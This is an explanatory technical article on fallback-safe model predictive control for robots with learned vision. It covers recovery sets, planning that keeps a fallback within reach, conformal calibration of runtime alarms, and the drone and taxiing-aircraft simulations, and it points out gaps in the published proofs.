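# Fallback-safe model predictive control: Rohan Sinha, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone on making a robot's failure alarm usable

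## The problem: an alarm does not tell a robot how to stay safe

Fallback-safe model predictive control is a way to control a robot whose learned vision may fail without warning. The robot uses its vision while the vision works, but it moves only in ways that keep a safe alternative available. An alarm triggers that alternative when the vision becomes unreliable. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone presented the method in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, 2023) and proved a bound on the probability that the robot breaks its safety limits.

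Rohan Sinha, the first author, studies how to keep robots reliable in conditions that their training data did not cover. According to *Student Speakers*, a May 2026 seminar announcement from Stanford University, he is a doctoral candidate under Marco Pavone in the university's Autonomous Systems Lab, has been a student researcher at Google DeepMind, and received an outstanding paper award from the 2024 Robotics: Science and Systems conference.

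### Vision, estimates and alarms

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drone that delivers parcels in a city. The drone's controller needs the state, which here includes the drone's position, speed and orientation and the locations of obstacles. Ordinary sensors supply some of this, but the rest has to come from camera images. Nobody can write down a physical model of how a street scene turns into pixels, as an engineer can for a GPS receiver, so a deep neural network trained on many example images extracts the information. The controller has to act on the resulting state estimate because it has no access to the true state.

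Such networks do well on images that resemble their training images, but their output may be badly wrong on an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike the training data. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the term has no agreed definition. It can mean that the conditions as a whole have shifted, as when a drone that learned by day flies at night, or that the conditions are the same but the input is rare, so the training set held too few examples like it. In either case, the network's own confidence doesn't reliably show whether its output is right, since image classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers on OOD data.

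This is why engineers add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the system while it operates. At each step the monitor computes an anomaly score, which is higher when there is less reason to trust the vision, and it raises an alarm when the score gets too high. A common method is to train a second network to compress and reconstruct the training images, then measure how badly it reconstructs a new one. Such scores tend to rise when the vision goes wrong, but in general they are not guaranteed to. Sinha and colleagues cite a proof that in a number of settings no algorithm can learn out-of-distribution (OOD) detection reliably from examples.

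The controller uses model predictive control (MPC). It plans several steps ahead with a model of how the robot moves, carries out the first step, takes new measurements and plans again. A robust version of MPC adds a safety margin for wind and errors in the state estimate, based on an error bound that the designer picks in advance. If the bound is half a metre, the plan keeps the drone half a metre further from a wall than a perfect estimate would require. If the estimate is off by six metres, the drone could hit the wall despite that margin.

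Even a correct and prompt alarm may not keep the drone safe. Suppose its vision fails above a busy street and the alarm sounds at once. The natural response is to land, but the drone may come down on the road or in a tree because it can no longer rely on its vision to choose a better place.

### Twenty runs in the rain

In a simulation of a simpler vehicle, an aircraft taxis along a runway with nothing to intervene if its perception fails. A network trained only on images of clear mornings uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the runway. A tracking controller steers using these two estimates. Sinha and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times, each time starting in clear weather and adding rain at 20 seconds. Before the rain, the errors in both estimates were too small to matter. The estimates got worse as soon as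 the rain started, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

The errors before the rain were small but not zero, so a monitor that treated any error as a failure would sound constantly. The monitor needs a threshold for how much error is too much, and it makes sense to base that threshold on the controller, because the controller determines how much error the aircraft can survive.

The aircraft also had no control over the rain that caused the failure. In other cases, a robot can stay within familiar conditions by its own choices, for instance by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres for which it has little data. Adding rainy images to the training set would probably help with rain, but Sinha and colleagues take it as a basic fact that nobody can anticipate every OOD failure. They conclude that triggering a fallback is the only reasonable response to failures of this kind.

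The runs cover one network, one simulator and one kind of weather, which the researchers picked to show the failure. They are enough to demonstrate that an adequate controller can drive a vehicle off the runway when its estimates go bad, but they don't measure how often rain would cause this in a real taxiing system.

### Why a robot cannot simply decline to act

The argument for designing the alarm and the response together goes back to the 2022 paper from the same laboratory. In it, Sinha and colleagues listed six research questions for robotics and defended what they called a system-level view, but proposed no algorithm. Machine-learning researchers usually measure how far a model's accuracy drops on unfamiliar data, one input at a time, while a roboticist has to care about what the whole robot does with a wrong output. If the drone's network misses an unfamiliar species of bird far away,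 probably nothing happens, but if it misses a nearby tree at high speed, a single bad image can make a collision unavoidable. A score that measures only how strange an image is cannot separate the harmless error from the dangerous one.

The later work starts from a premise in the 2022 paper, "A robot must always choose an action to take". This holds even while an alarm is sounding. A household robot arm can easily meet this requirement by leaving an unfamiliar plate on the table. A drone in the air has no equivalent option, since even hovering or switching off its motors is an action.

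Sinha and colleagues therefore concluded that engineers must design the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback jointly, because each depends on the others. A safe landing depends on where the drone is when the alarm sounds, which the normal controller determined some seconds earlier. How early the alarm must sound depends on how long the fallback needs. The fallback can use only the sensors that still work, and these may be too few for its intended plan. In 2022 the group called the certified combination of monitors and fallbacks in systems as complex as the drone "a broadly understudied problem". They also warned that, without restrictive assumptions, it is virtually impossible to prove an autonomous system safe. The 2023 paper nevertheless offers a proof, so its assumptions deserve close scrutiny.

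### What the 2023 paper claims

The method needs an alarm to determine when to stop using vision, so Sinha and colleagues are not arguing against failure detection. They make two more specific claims.

The first concerns the response. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone write that executing a fallback naively "can introduce additional hazards", and give the landing drone as an example. The controller therefore has to account for the fallback's limits during normal operation, while it can still act on them. In their method, it plans towards a recovery set, a region where the robot can stay safe with the few measurements that remain.

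The other claim is that the alarm must match the errors that the controller tolerates. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone define a perception fault as a state estimate error that exceeds the controller's error bound, and the alarm has to detect these faults. An anomaly score does not measure this error directly and is not in metres or degrees. A runway under light snow may get a high score while the position estimate remains good enough, and an ordinary-looking image may come with an estimate that is far off. The method uses conformal prediction, a technique for setting thresholds from past examples, to work out which scores go with intolerable errors.

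### What earlier methods took for granted

By 2023, several robotic systems already switched to a backup when an OOD score crossed a threshold. Sinha and colleagues name three as most similar to their own work, including a 2017 visual navigation system by Richter and Roy. They object that the backups in this line of work either suit only one application or rely on the naive assumption that the backup is always safe. Their example is handing control to a human, who may be asleep or may need ten seconds to understand the situation. Some of these systems also treated the learned component as perfect in normal conditions. Their detectors were either additional neural networks or approximate measures of uncertainty, so nobody could give a strong guarantee for the whole system.

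A safety filter checks each command from an untrusted controller and changes it, as little as possible, if it would take the robot out of a set of states from which safety is assured. Here the backup does come with a proof of safety, but the proof depends on knowing the robot's state. According to Sinha and colleagues, existing filters assume either perfect knowledge of the state or an estimate of known accuracy. The filters also require every command to remain compatible with a backup policy that never uses learned components. This is reasonable if the robot can do its work without learned vision, but much too cautious for a drone that needs its camera to find a way between buildings.

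*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) describes a verified switching scheme that illustrates the dependence on the state. Mitsch and Platzer start with a mathematical model of a controller and its physical surroundings, along with a formal proof that the model is safe, and derive monitors that compare the real system with the model during operation. When the system's behaviour no longer fits the model, a verified fail-safe action takes over. One monitor checks in advance that the chosen command will keep the system safe until the next decision, even if the physics deviates from the model by a bounded amount.

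Their running example is a water tank with level $x$ and capacity $m$, whose controller makes a decision at least every $\varepsilon$ time units. If the controller never chooses an inflow above

$$\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},$$

the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. With an imperfect sensor the controller knows only a reading $x_s$, which may differ from the true level by up to $u$. Leaving aside errors in the pump and the clock, the limit becomes

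$$\frac{m-x_s-u}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof holds again once the controller allows slightly less inflow, but this depends on $u$ being a known number. No useful $u$ exists for the runway network in the rain, and Mitsch and Platzer stress that guarantees are impossible if reality can deviate from the model without limit.

Control engineers have other tools for imperfect estimates. Output-feedback MPC, for instance, plans with bounds on the estimation error that hold at all times, and some recent variants learn from data how a vision system's error varies with the robot's state. These variants require a fixed environment, in which the same state always produces the same image. Rain violates this requirement because it changes the image even when the aircraft is standing still.

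The planning half of the method most closely resembles fault-tolerant MPC. A spacecraft approaching another can restrict its path so that it could still abort if some of its thrusters failed, and work on automated cars has used contingency plans in a similar way. Sinha and colleagues adopt the idea of changing normal operation so that a way out always exists, but they object that much of the earlier work assumes perfect detection of the fault and perfect functioning before it. That assumption is more plausible for hardware than for vision, because a dead thruster produces no thrust, while a vision network whose error has grown from ten centimetres to two metres keeps producing numbers in the same format.

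This account of earlier work comes from Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone themselves, and researchers tend to describe earlier work in a way that leaves a gap for their own. Still, the ModelPlex example supports their central point about the state, and later work also distinguishes detecting a failure from preventing harm. In *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey of robots that use learned models, Gao, Gautam and colleagues write that detection alone cannot prevent harm, and they treat monitoring, permission to execute a command and recovery as separate functions. They add that stopping is not always safe, because a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and cutting the power may make a robot drop its load. They also write that a safety filter still needs fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, and they list protection against state-estimation errors shared by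 several safeguards among the open problems. The weakness that the 2023 paper set out to address is therefore still general.

### The set-up

Sinha and colleagues require the robot's state and control inputs to stay within given limits at every step of a fixed-length run, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses the risk tolerance $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the chance of breaking a limit during a run may be at most one in ten. Disturbances such as wind act on the robot throughout, and their maximum size is known. Each run also has its own environment, such as weather of a certain type and severity, which is drawn at random at the start and which the robot cannot observe directly.

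At every step the perception system produces a state estimate, and the theory allows the error in that estimate to grow without limit. The theory also doesn't require the anomaly score to be accurate. If the score were unrelated to the true error, the safety guarantee would still hold, but the fallback would interrupt the robot's work more often than necessary.

The theory assumes a fallback measurement, meaning part of the information about the state that stays exact at all times, whatever happens to the vision. For the taxiing aircraft, this is its speed, which internal encoders measure. This is a strong assumption, because real encoders slip and real inertial sensors drift, and the formulation does not allow for either.

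The problem also assumes that the system is not observable from the fallback measurement, so even a complete record of these measurements does not determine the full state. For example, two aircraft that taxi in parallel at the same speed, one on the centre line and the other four metres to the left, have identical speed records. If the record did determine position, the aircraft could work out where it was without a camera, and the loss of vision would be only an inconvenience. Instead, when the alarm sounds, the robot has its last trustworthy estimate, which goes out of date as disturbances move the robot, and a measurement that is perfectly accurate but cannot reveal where the robot is.

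## Planning so that a safe fallback is always within reach

Sinha and colleagues' controller plans a fallback at every step while the robot's vision still works, and it rules out any move that would leave the robot without one.

An invented example shows how much room this takes. A vehicle travels along a track at 10 m/s and must stop by the 100 m mark. Its camera measures its position to within 1 m, and an encoder measures its speed exactly. It brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 5 seconds and 25 m to stop. Nothing disturbs its motion, and its controller makes a new plan every second.

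### Safe states and recoverable states

At 80 m and full speed, the vehicle has not yet broken its limit, but it will, because it has 20 m left and needs 25. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a paper about learned controllers for mobile phone networks, Al-Eryani (2026) distinguishes the safe set from the recoverable set. The safe set contains all the states that respect the limits, including some from which the fallback cannot bring the system back without breaking a limit on the way. The recoverable set excludes those states. A state that is safe but not recoverable is "already lost", and an alarm at that point comes too late. Al-Eryani considers confusing the two sets a common error in applied work.

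Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the recoverable set for a given backup policy and time horizon. It contains the states from which the policy keeps the system safe throughout and brings it into a chosen final set by the end. If the policy is to brake and the final set is "at rest by the 100 m mark", the vehicle can recover from position $p$ and speed $v$ as long as

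$$p + \frac{v^2}{4} \le 100.$$

At 10 m/s the last recoverable position is therefore 75 m.

A controller can use this idea even if nothing has been proved about how the robot normally drives. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) certify only a trusted recovery mode, and their controller switches to it before the vehicle leaves the region from which recovery is certain. The method repeatedly brought a full-scale autonomous racing car back from the limits of its grip in the rain. But the test for when to switch compares the car's current state with a reference path, and a vehicle whose vision has failed can no longer determine its current state.

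The example vehicle has to make the check one step ahead, using an estimate of its position. If it cruises for another second, it covers 10 m before it can respond to an alarm. Braking takes another 25 m, and the vehicle may already be 1 m past its estimated position. It therefore needs 36 m to stop, so to stop within 100 m it can keep cruising only up to an estimated 64 m. If it cruises at an estimated 70 m and the alarm sounds one step later, it may already be at 81 m and not stop until 106 m. Even a correct and prompt alarm can't prevent this, because the mistake was the decision to keep cruising a second earlier.

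### Choosing the error bound and the recovery set

The designer first chooses the error bound, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of tolerable errors. Writing $x_t$ for the true state at step $t$ and $\hat x_t$ for the estimate, the perception is reliable when

$$x_t - \hat x_t \in \mathcal{E}.$$

A larger bound on estimation error makes normal driving more cautious, while a smaller one lets the robot drive closer to its limits but means more estimates count as faults, so the fallback interrupts its work more often. Sinha and colleagues advise choosing a bound large enough to cover at least the errors that occur in reasonable conditions. The theory doesn't determine how much larger it should be.

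Next comes the recovery set $\mathcal{X}_R$, together with a recovery policy $\pi_R$ that reads only the fallback measurement $y = g(x)$. If $f$ is the model of the robot's motion and $\mathcal{W}$ the set of possible disturbances, the two must satisfy

$$f\bigl(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w\bigr) \in \mathcal{X}_R \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}_R,\ w \in \mathcal{W}.$$

A robot that starts in the set and follows the policy therefore never leaves it, whatever the disturbances. For the delivery drone, the set could be all states in which it sits motionless in a field, and the policy could be to keep the motors off. The drone can stay in the field without its camera, although it needed the camera to find the field. For the vehicle, the set is every position up to 100 m at zero speed, and the policy is to keep the brakes on.

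Sinha and colleagues concede that when part of a robot's state is unobservable, no policy can keep the robot safe wherever it starts. They claim only that engineers can often find a region of starting points from which some policy can. An engineer can propose a region and check before deployment that it has this property, or compute one with existing algorithms.

### Two plans with the same first step

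At each step the controller makes two plans. The nominal plan $u$ does the robot's job and may use the full estimate. The fallback plan $u^F$ uses only the fallback measurement and must end in the recovery set. Each has $T+1$ inputs, numbered from 0 to $T$. The reachable set $\mathcal{R}_k$ contains every state the robot could be in after $k$ steps of the fallback plan, given the estimate, the error bound and the possible disturbances. With $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ for the permitted states and inputs, the controller solves

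$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & C(\hat x_t, u, u^F)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathcal{R}_k \subseteq \mathcal{X} \ \text{ and } \ u^F_k\bigl(g(\mathcal{R}_k)\bigr) \subseteq \mathcal{U} \quad \text{for } k = 0,\dots,T,\\
& \mathcal{R}_{T+1} \subseteq \mathcal{X}_R,\\
& u_0(\hat x_t) = u^F_0(y_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

The cost $C$ measures how well the nominal plan performs the task. The first two lines of constraints require every possible fallback run to stay within the limits and reach the recovery set. The last line makes the two plans begin with the same input, so the first step of the nominal plan is also the first step of a valid fallback. The safety constraints apply only to the fallback, so the later steps of the nominal plan may be dangerous, but the robot never commits to them because it plans again after the first step.

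When the alarm goes off, the controller ignores the new estimate and uses the fallback plan from the previous step, whose first input the robot has already carried out. It applies the remaining $T$ inputs and then follows the recovery policy for the rest of the run.

Other groups use the same two-plan structure. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) applies it to several robots moving among each other and sets the length of each plan separately, so the contingency plan can be long enough to reach a safe resting state. Both of its plans start from a measured state, whereas those of Sinha and colleagues start from an estimate that may be wrong.

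How exactly a computer can solve the problem depends on the robot. When the motion model is linear and the limits are linear inequalities, Sinha and colleagues build the fallback from planned inputs plus a fixed linear correction based on the fallback measurement. The size of the reachable sets then doesn't depend on the plan, so the designer can compute the safety margins in advance. The remaining problem is a convex quadratic program, a standard type that solvers handle quickly.

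For nonlinear models they propose an approximation in which the controller draws random sequences of disturbances and errors, simulates the fallback under each, and requires every simulated run to stay within the limits. A plan can pass this test and still violate the limits under a sequence the controller didn't draw. The safety theorem requires the limits to hold for every permitted sequence, so it doesn't strictly apply to this approximation.

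### Why the margin grows

The reachable sets in the paper are larger than the 1 m margin in the vehicle example suggests. In the linear case, the distance between the planned fallback and the later estimates lies in a set $\mathcal{F}_k$ that grows according to

$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \{0\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{k+1} = (A + BKC)(\mathcal{F}_k \oplus \mathcal{E}) \oplus \mathcal{W} \oplus \mathcal{E}.$$

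Here $A$ and $B$ describe the motion, $C$ picks out the fallback measurement, $K$ is the correction, and $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The margin for the true state is $\mathcal{F}_k \oplus \mathcal{E}$. The error bound appears twice in each step, once for the error in the current estimate and once for the error in the next one.

For the vehicle, each step therefore adds 2 m. No correction can reduce this, because speed gives no information about position. One second of cruising and five of braking make six steps, over which the margin grows from 1 m to 13 m. The vehicle now needs 10 + 25 + 13 = 48 m, and the cruising limit falls from 64 m to 52 m. An error bound of 2 m would lower it to 39 m.

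These extra 12 m are for the case in which nothing goes wrong and the controller has to plan again from a new estimate. The braking itself doesn't use the camera and doesn't need the extra margin, since a vehicle that brakes one step after an estimated 64 m stops by 100 m.

Suppose the vehicle is cruising at an estimated 64 m but is actually at 65 m. A second later it is at 75 m, but the new estimate may be 76 m. Allowing for another metre of error, the controller calculates that braking at once could end at 102 m, so it finds no valid plan, even though the vehicle could stop in time and its vision is working as specified. With the larger margins, the vehicle would have stopped cruising at 52 m. The next estimate would then be at most 64 m, and the margin for the five braking steps is 11 m, so the calculation gives 64 + 25 + 11 = 100 m and the old braking plan remains valid.

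### Why a valid plan always exists

Theorem 1 of the paper makes this a general guarantee. It assumes that the controller finds a plan at the first step, that no alarm sounds at that step, and that the estimation error stays within the bound at every step before the alarm. Under these assumptions, the controller can find a plan at every step until the alarm, and the robot stays within its limits before and after the alarm.

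The proof constructs a valid plan at each step from the previous step's fallback. It removes the input that the robot has just carried out and adds the recovery policy at the end, which keeps the plan the right length. The new fallback's reachable sets, calculated from the new estimate, lie inside those calculated a step earlier, so they also respect the limits. The large margins are needed to guarantee this nesting. The old fallback ended in the recovery set, and the recovery policy keeps the robot there for the extra step. The nominal plan can copy the first input of the new fallback, which satisfies the requirement that the two plans start with the same input. The controller may well find a better solution, but this one is always available.

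If an alarm sounds, the fallback from the previous step takes the robot to the recovery set, and the recovery policy keeps it there. An alarm at the same step as the fault is early enough, since the controller never uses that step's estimate, but a later alarm may be too late. For example, if the estimate jumps to 40 m when the vehicle is at 70 m and no alarm sounds, the controller plans to keep cruising. Theorem 1 assumes that this does not happen, and the alarm has to be calibrated to make it rare.

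The published proof is too brief about the period after the alarm. It relies there on a lemma about reachable sets that assumes estimation errors stay within the bound throughout the fallback, but the alarm exists for cases in which the errors exceed that bound.

The conclusion still holds because the fallback uses only the fallback measurement, so later estimates don't affect the robot's motion, however inaccurate they are. One can therefore replace them with hypothetical estimates that equal the true state. Their error is zero, which every error bound allows, so the lemma applies and the true state stays inside the planned sets. Sinha and colleagues note that zero lies within the bound, but they use this fact only for the last phase, when the robot is already in the recovery set.

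This argument requires the fallback measurement to be exact. If the vehicle is travelling at 11 m/s when its encoder reads 10, cruising for a second and then braking takes 41.25 m instead of 35 m. A generous margin might cover the difference, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### When planning fails although the vision works

The proof also requires the recovery set to be invariant for the state estimates as well as for the true state. When a robot in the set follows the recovery policy, its next estimate must also lie in the set, for any permitted estimation error. In a footnote, Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails for a landed drone. The drone doesn't move, but if it sits at the edge of a permitted landing zone, an error of a few centimetres can put its estimated position outside the zone.

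The example vehicle has the same problem. From an estimated 64 m, it has exactly enough room for five steps of braking. But the new plan needs a sixth step, in which the vehicle stands still. The margin still grows by another 2 m during that step, so the calculated stopping point moves to 102 m and the controller finds no valid plan.

The paper's remedy, taken from earlier work by Koller and colleagues, is to trigger the fallback whenever planning fails, as well as when the alarm sounds. The fallback from the previous step is still valid for the true state, so the robot stays safe, but it may abandon its task unnecessarily. Sinha and colleagues say that planning never failed in this way in their simulations.

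### Two flights of a simulated drone

They tested the planning on a simplified drone that moves in a vertical plane, with a linear motion model and steps of 0.15 seconds. The fallback plan covers 11 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The drone has exact readings of its tilt and velocity. A hypothetical vision system gives its position to within 5 cm in each direction, until it fails and returns random positions between −10 and 10. Wind can push the drone sideways by about 0.33 m/s. According to the recursion above, wind and estimation errors together add about 15 cm to the sideways margin at each step. Over the full fallback plan, that comes to about 1.7 m, which is large compared with the vision system's 5 cm error.

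In the first simulation, the drone tries to land at a marked point, and its vision fails after 1.5 seconds. The fallback is to abort the landing and climb away, which is safe in open air even if the drone doesn't know its position. The recovery set is the region above an altitude of 2. As printed in the appendix, this set includes falling drones, which would leave it at once, so it needs a condition on speed too. The fallback-safe controller aborts the landing and flies away. A naive robust controller, which makes a single plan and assumes that the error bound always holds, crashes into the ground.

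That comparison shows the danger of ignoring faults. It doesn't show that the controller has to prepare before a fault, because the naive controller never looks for a fallback at all. The second simulation addresses this.

Here the drone starts on one side of a road 2 units wide and has to reach a point in the air on the other side, while staying inside a box 20 units wide and 4 high. Without vision it can't avoid the edges of the box, so the fallback is to land on either side of the road, but not on it. This gives two separate recovery sets. The controller solves the planning problem once for each and uses the valid plan with the lower objective value. At first it keeps the near side within reach. Sinha and colleagues describe the drone slowing down and descending until it finds that it can cross safely, then switching to a fallback on the far side.

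The comparison controller flies normally and looks for a fallback only after the fault, starting from the last good estimate. By then no safe landing is within reach. Because the software penalizes constraint violations rather than forbidding them, it returns a plan to land on the road instead of reporting an error. Both controllers receive the same perfect alarm, so the difference in outcome comes from what each did before the fault.

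Both simulations illustrate the method with individual flights, and Sinha and colleagues report no failure rates. The monitor is perfect because it compares the estimate with the true position, which no real monitor could do. The runs seem to demonstrate the planning mechanism under the conditions that Theorem 1 assumes.

They also give no figure for how much time the drone lost by slowing down. Kim and colleagues measured a related loss of performance in safety filters that have perfect state information. In their simulation, a robot has to pass through a corridor while a faster obstacle sweeps along it, and the backup is to hide in a side pocket. One filter accepts the normal controller's command only if the robot could switch to the backup one step later. It left the normal controller in charge for 55.3% of the steps, and the robot never reached its goal. Another filter, which also checks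 later switching times, left the normal controller in charge for 87.5% of the steps, and the robot got through. These are averages over only five trials.

Fallback-safe MPC has the same one-step requirement as the first filter. It can't postpone the switch as the second filter does, because the vision may fail at the next step and the normal controller can't continue without it. However, the first filter always uses the same backup manoeuvre, while fallback-safe MPC plans a new one at each step and can choose between landing zones. This freedom probably recovers some of the lost performance, but the drone simulations don't measure how much.

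## Calibrating the alarm and testing the whole system

Theorem 1 guarantees the robot's safety only if an alarm sounds by the first perception fault. An alarm that sounded at every step would meet this condition, but it would prevent the robot from doing its task. The monitor therefore needs a threshold that lets it catch nearly all faults while rarely raising false alarms.

### Learning the threshold from recorded faults

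Before deployment, engineers run the robot many times under a supervisor, a program with access to the true state. A simulator provides this state easily, while a real aircraft would need a separate and very precise positioning system to measure it. The supervisor compares the estimate with the true state at every step and triggers the fallback at the first fault. The engineers collect the anomaly scores from these first faults in a set $\mathcal{A}$, so $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of runs with a fault.

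In operation, Algorithm 2 of the paper compares each new score $a$ with the recorded ones. If there are no ties, it computes

$$q = \frac{(\text{number of recorded fault scores above } a) + 1}{|\mathcal{A}| + 1}$$

and raises an alarm when $q \le 1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a setting that the designer chooses. The robot carries on only if its current score is lower than nearly all the recorded fault scores. The algorithm breaks ties at random.

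The method works because, if a new fault comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the joint ranking. So the chance that it lands among the lowest few is known in advance, whatever the scores measure and however they are distributed. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used this to calibrate warning systems for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. Their guarantee covers one warning decision at a time, but a robot checks its monitor at every step of a run.

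### Why one score per run is enough

Consecutive camera images look alike. If rain spoils the image at 20 seconds, it probably spoils the next one too, and both scores go up. Forty scores from one run are therefore not independent, and a guarantee for a single step doesn't directly extend to the whole run.

Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the first fault in each run. Separate runs are independent, so their first-fault scores are too. The robot needs no guarantee about later faults, because by then it should be following the fallback and ignoring the estimates. An alarm before the fault also keeps it safe. The chance that the monitor raises no alarm up to and including the first fault is therefore no greater than the chance that it raises none at that step, and calibration controls the latter.

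The same shortcut doesn't work for false alarms. In a run without a fault, the monitor can raise a false alarm at any step, and the theory puts no limit on how often this happens.

Lemma 2 states the resulting bound:

$$\Pr(\text{missed detection} \mid \text{fault}) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

$P$ is the distribution of the state, estimate and score at the first fault in the calibration runs, and $P'$ is the corresponding distribution in operation, among runs with no earlier alarm. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

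The sentence after the lemma mistakenly omits "1 minus" and gives the minimum probability of a timely warning as $\delta + 1/(|\mathcal{A}|+1)$. The paper also uses $\delta'$ in two senses. At first it is the reduced setting, $\delta - 1/(|\mathcal{A}|+1)$, that keeps the total within a tolerance of $\delta$. In the experiments it is the total, $\delta + 1/(|\mathcal{A}|+1)$. This report uses $\delta$ for the algorithm's setting and "total tolerance" for that sum.

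### An example with 29 faults

Suppose engineers have recorded 29 faults and accept a total tolerance of 10%, or 3/30. The term $1/(|\mathcal{A}|+1)$ is 1/30, so they set $\delta$ to the remaining 2/30, or about 0.067. The alarm then sounds whenever a score is above the second-lowest recorded fault score, and half the time when it equals that score.

The monitor misses a new fault only if the fault's score is the lowest or second-lowest of the 30. On average this happens in 2 cases out of 30, or 6.7%, which is 1/30 below the 10%. That margin allows for rounding. For example, if an engineer types 0.0667, slightly more than 2/30, the threshold moves up to the third-lowest score and the average miss rate rises to 10%.

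These averages are taken over different calibration sets as well as different runs, but in practice engineers calibrate once and keep the threshold. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the detection rate for a fixed calibration set follows a beta distribution, here with parameters 28 and 2. Its mean is 28/30, but about 20% of calibration sets produce a monitor that misses more than 10% of faults. If an airline installed one such threshold in its whole fleet, every aircraft would have the same high miss rate.

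The textbook's remedy is to calibrate at a stricter level. If the alarm sounds above the lowest of the 29 scores, only about 5% of calibration sets lead to a miss rate over 10%, but there are more false alarms. Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, use this kind of guarantee for a car that follows another, because their calibration data stay fixed while the car drives. Their formula is simpler than the exact beta calculation, but it would need more than 150 recorded faults, instead of 29, to give 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 10%.

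The number of recorded faults also limits how strict the tolerance can be. Under the paper's rule, a total tolerance of 10% needs more than 9 recorded faults, and 1% needs more than 99. With exactly 9 faults and a 10% tolerance, $\delta$ is zero and the alarm is always on. If one run in three has a fault, collecting enough faults for the 1% tolerance takes about 300 runs.

Luo and colleagues recommend recording about 1.5 times the minimum number of faults, so 14 faults for a tolerance of 10%. They also prove that having too few faults makes false alarms unavoidable for any method based only on the ranking of scores. With four recorded faults and a 10% tolerance, such a method must give false alarms in at least half of all safe cases.

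### From missed faults to the safety of a run

Theorem 2 combines the alarm with the planner. If the monitor misses no fault, Theorem 1 keeps the robot within its limits, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Pr(\text{safe run}) &\ge 1 - \Pr(\text{fault})\,\Pr(\text{missed detection} \mid \text{fault})\\
&\ge 1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|+1} - \mathrm{TV}(P,P').
\end{aligned}
$$

Theorem 1's two conditions on the first step still apply.

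The second line replaces the probability of a fault with 1, which makes the result cautious. If faults occur in a third of runs and the monitor misses 10% of them, only 3.3% of runs contain a missed fault. Some of those runs will end well, for example because the estimate recovers in time. But a designer can't claim the lower figure without knowing how often faults occur.

### Do the calibration runs match real operation?

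In Corollary 1, Sinha and colleagues set the shift term to zero under two conditions. The environments must come from the same distribution during calibration and operation, and the engineers must collect their data with the fallback-safe controller under the supervisor. The probability of a safe run is then at least $1-\delta-1/(|\mathcal{A}|+1)$.

The published proof has a gap here. It considers only deployed runs in which no alarm sounded before the fault, and it assumes their scores have the same distribution as those of the recorded runs. But the monitor's alarms determine which runs remain, and those tend to have low scores.

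Suppose half of all faults come from fog, which thickens slowly, and half from sudden glare. Fog raises the score well before the estimate fails, so the monitor always sounds the alarm before a fog fault. Only glare runs then reach their first fault without an alarm. If the monitor in the 29-fault example misses 2 faults in 30, all from glare, it misses 2 in 15 of the glare runs, or 13%. The proof assumes it misses at most 10% of these runs.

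The safety bound still holds, but proving it takes a different argument, which pairs each deployed run with an imaginary supervised run that has the same weather, wind and images. The two runs are identical until the first alarm. If the alarm sounds at or before the first fault, the deployed robot is safe. If it doesn't, both runs reach the same fault with the same score, and the supervised run's score does come from the calibration distribution. The chance that a deployed run contains a missed fault is therefore at most $\delta + 1/(|\mathcal{A}|+1)$.

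This restores the guarantee for a whole run, but not necessarily the miss rate per fault. If early alarms stop the robot before fog causes any faults, glare causes all the remaining faults, and the monitor misses 13% of them.

The pairing works only if both runs use the same controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes the more general point that a threshold is valid for the control policy that produced its data and needs an extra margin if that policy changes.

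It also matters that the robot stops normal operation at the first alarm and, in the 2023 method, never resumes it. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports results for a robot controller that keeps working and replans more often when its uncertainty is high. The controller's uncertainty score should have exceeded the threshold in 10% of cases, but it did so in 15.6% of cases in runs with a fixed replanning schedule and 33.3% in the controller's own runs. The second rate was higher because the extra replanning produced more readings from the uncertain situations.

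### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues tested the whole system on the taxiing aircraft in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft's vision network was trained on 40,000 labelled images from clear-morning conditions. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of a second network trained on the same images. The aircraft taxied at 5 m/s and had to stay within 6 m of the centre line. Its fallback was to brake to a stop. The error bound was 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 m in position.

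Every run started in clear weather, and the weather stayed clear in two thirds of them. In the rest, one of seven disturbances began after 13 to 19 seconds and grew over five seconds to a randomly chosen severity. The seven were darkness, motion blur, image noise, rain, rain with blur, snow on the tarmac, and falling snow with snow on the tarmac.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 supervised runs and tested it on 900 new ones. The rate of missed detections stayed within the bound at every setting. The false alarm rate was near zero for total tolerances as low as 5%. In the runs they show for a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. They calculated that over 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have failed without the fallback.

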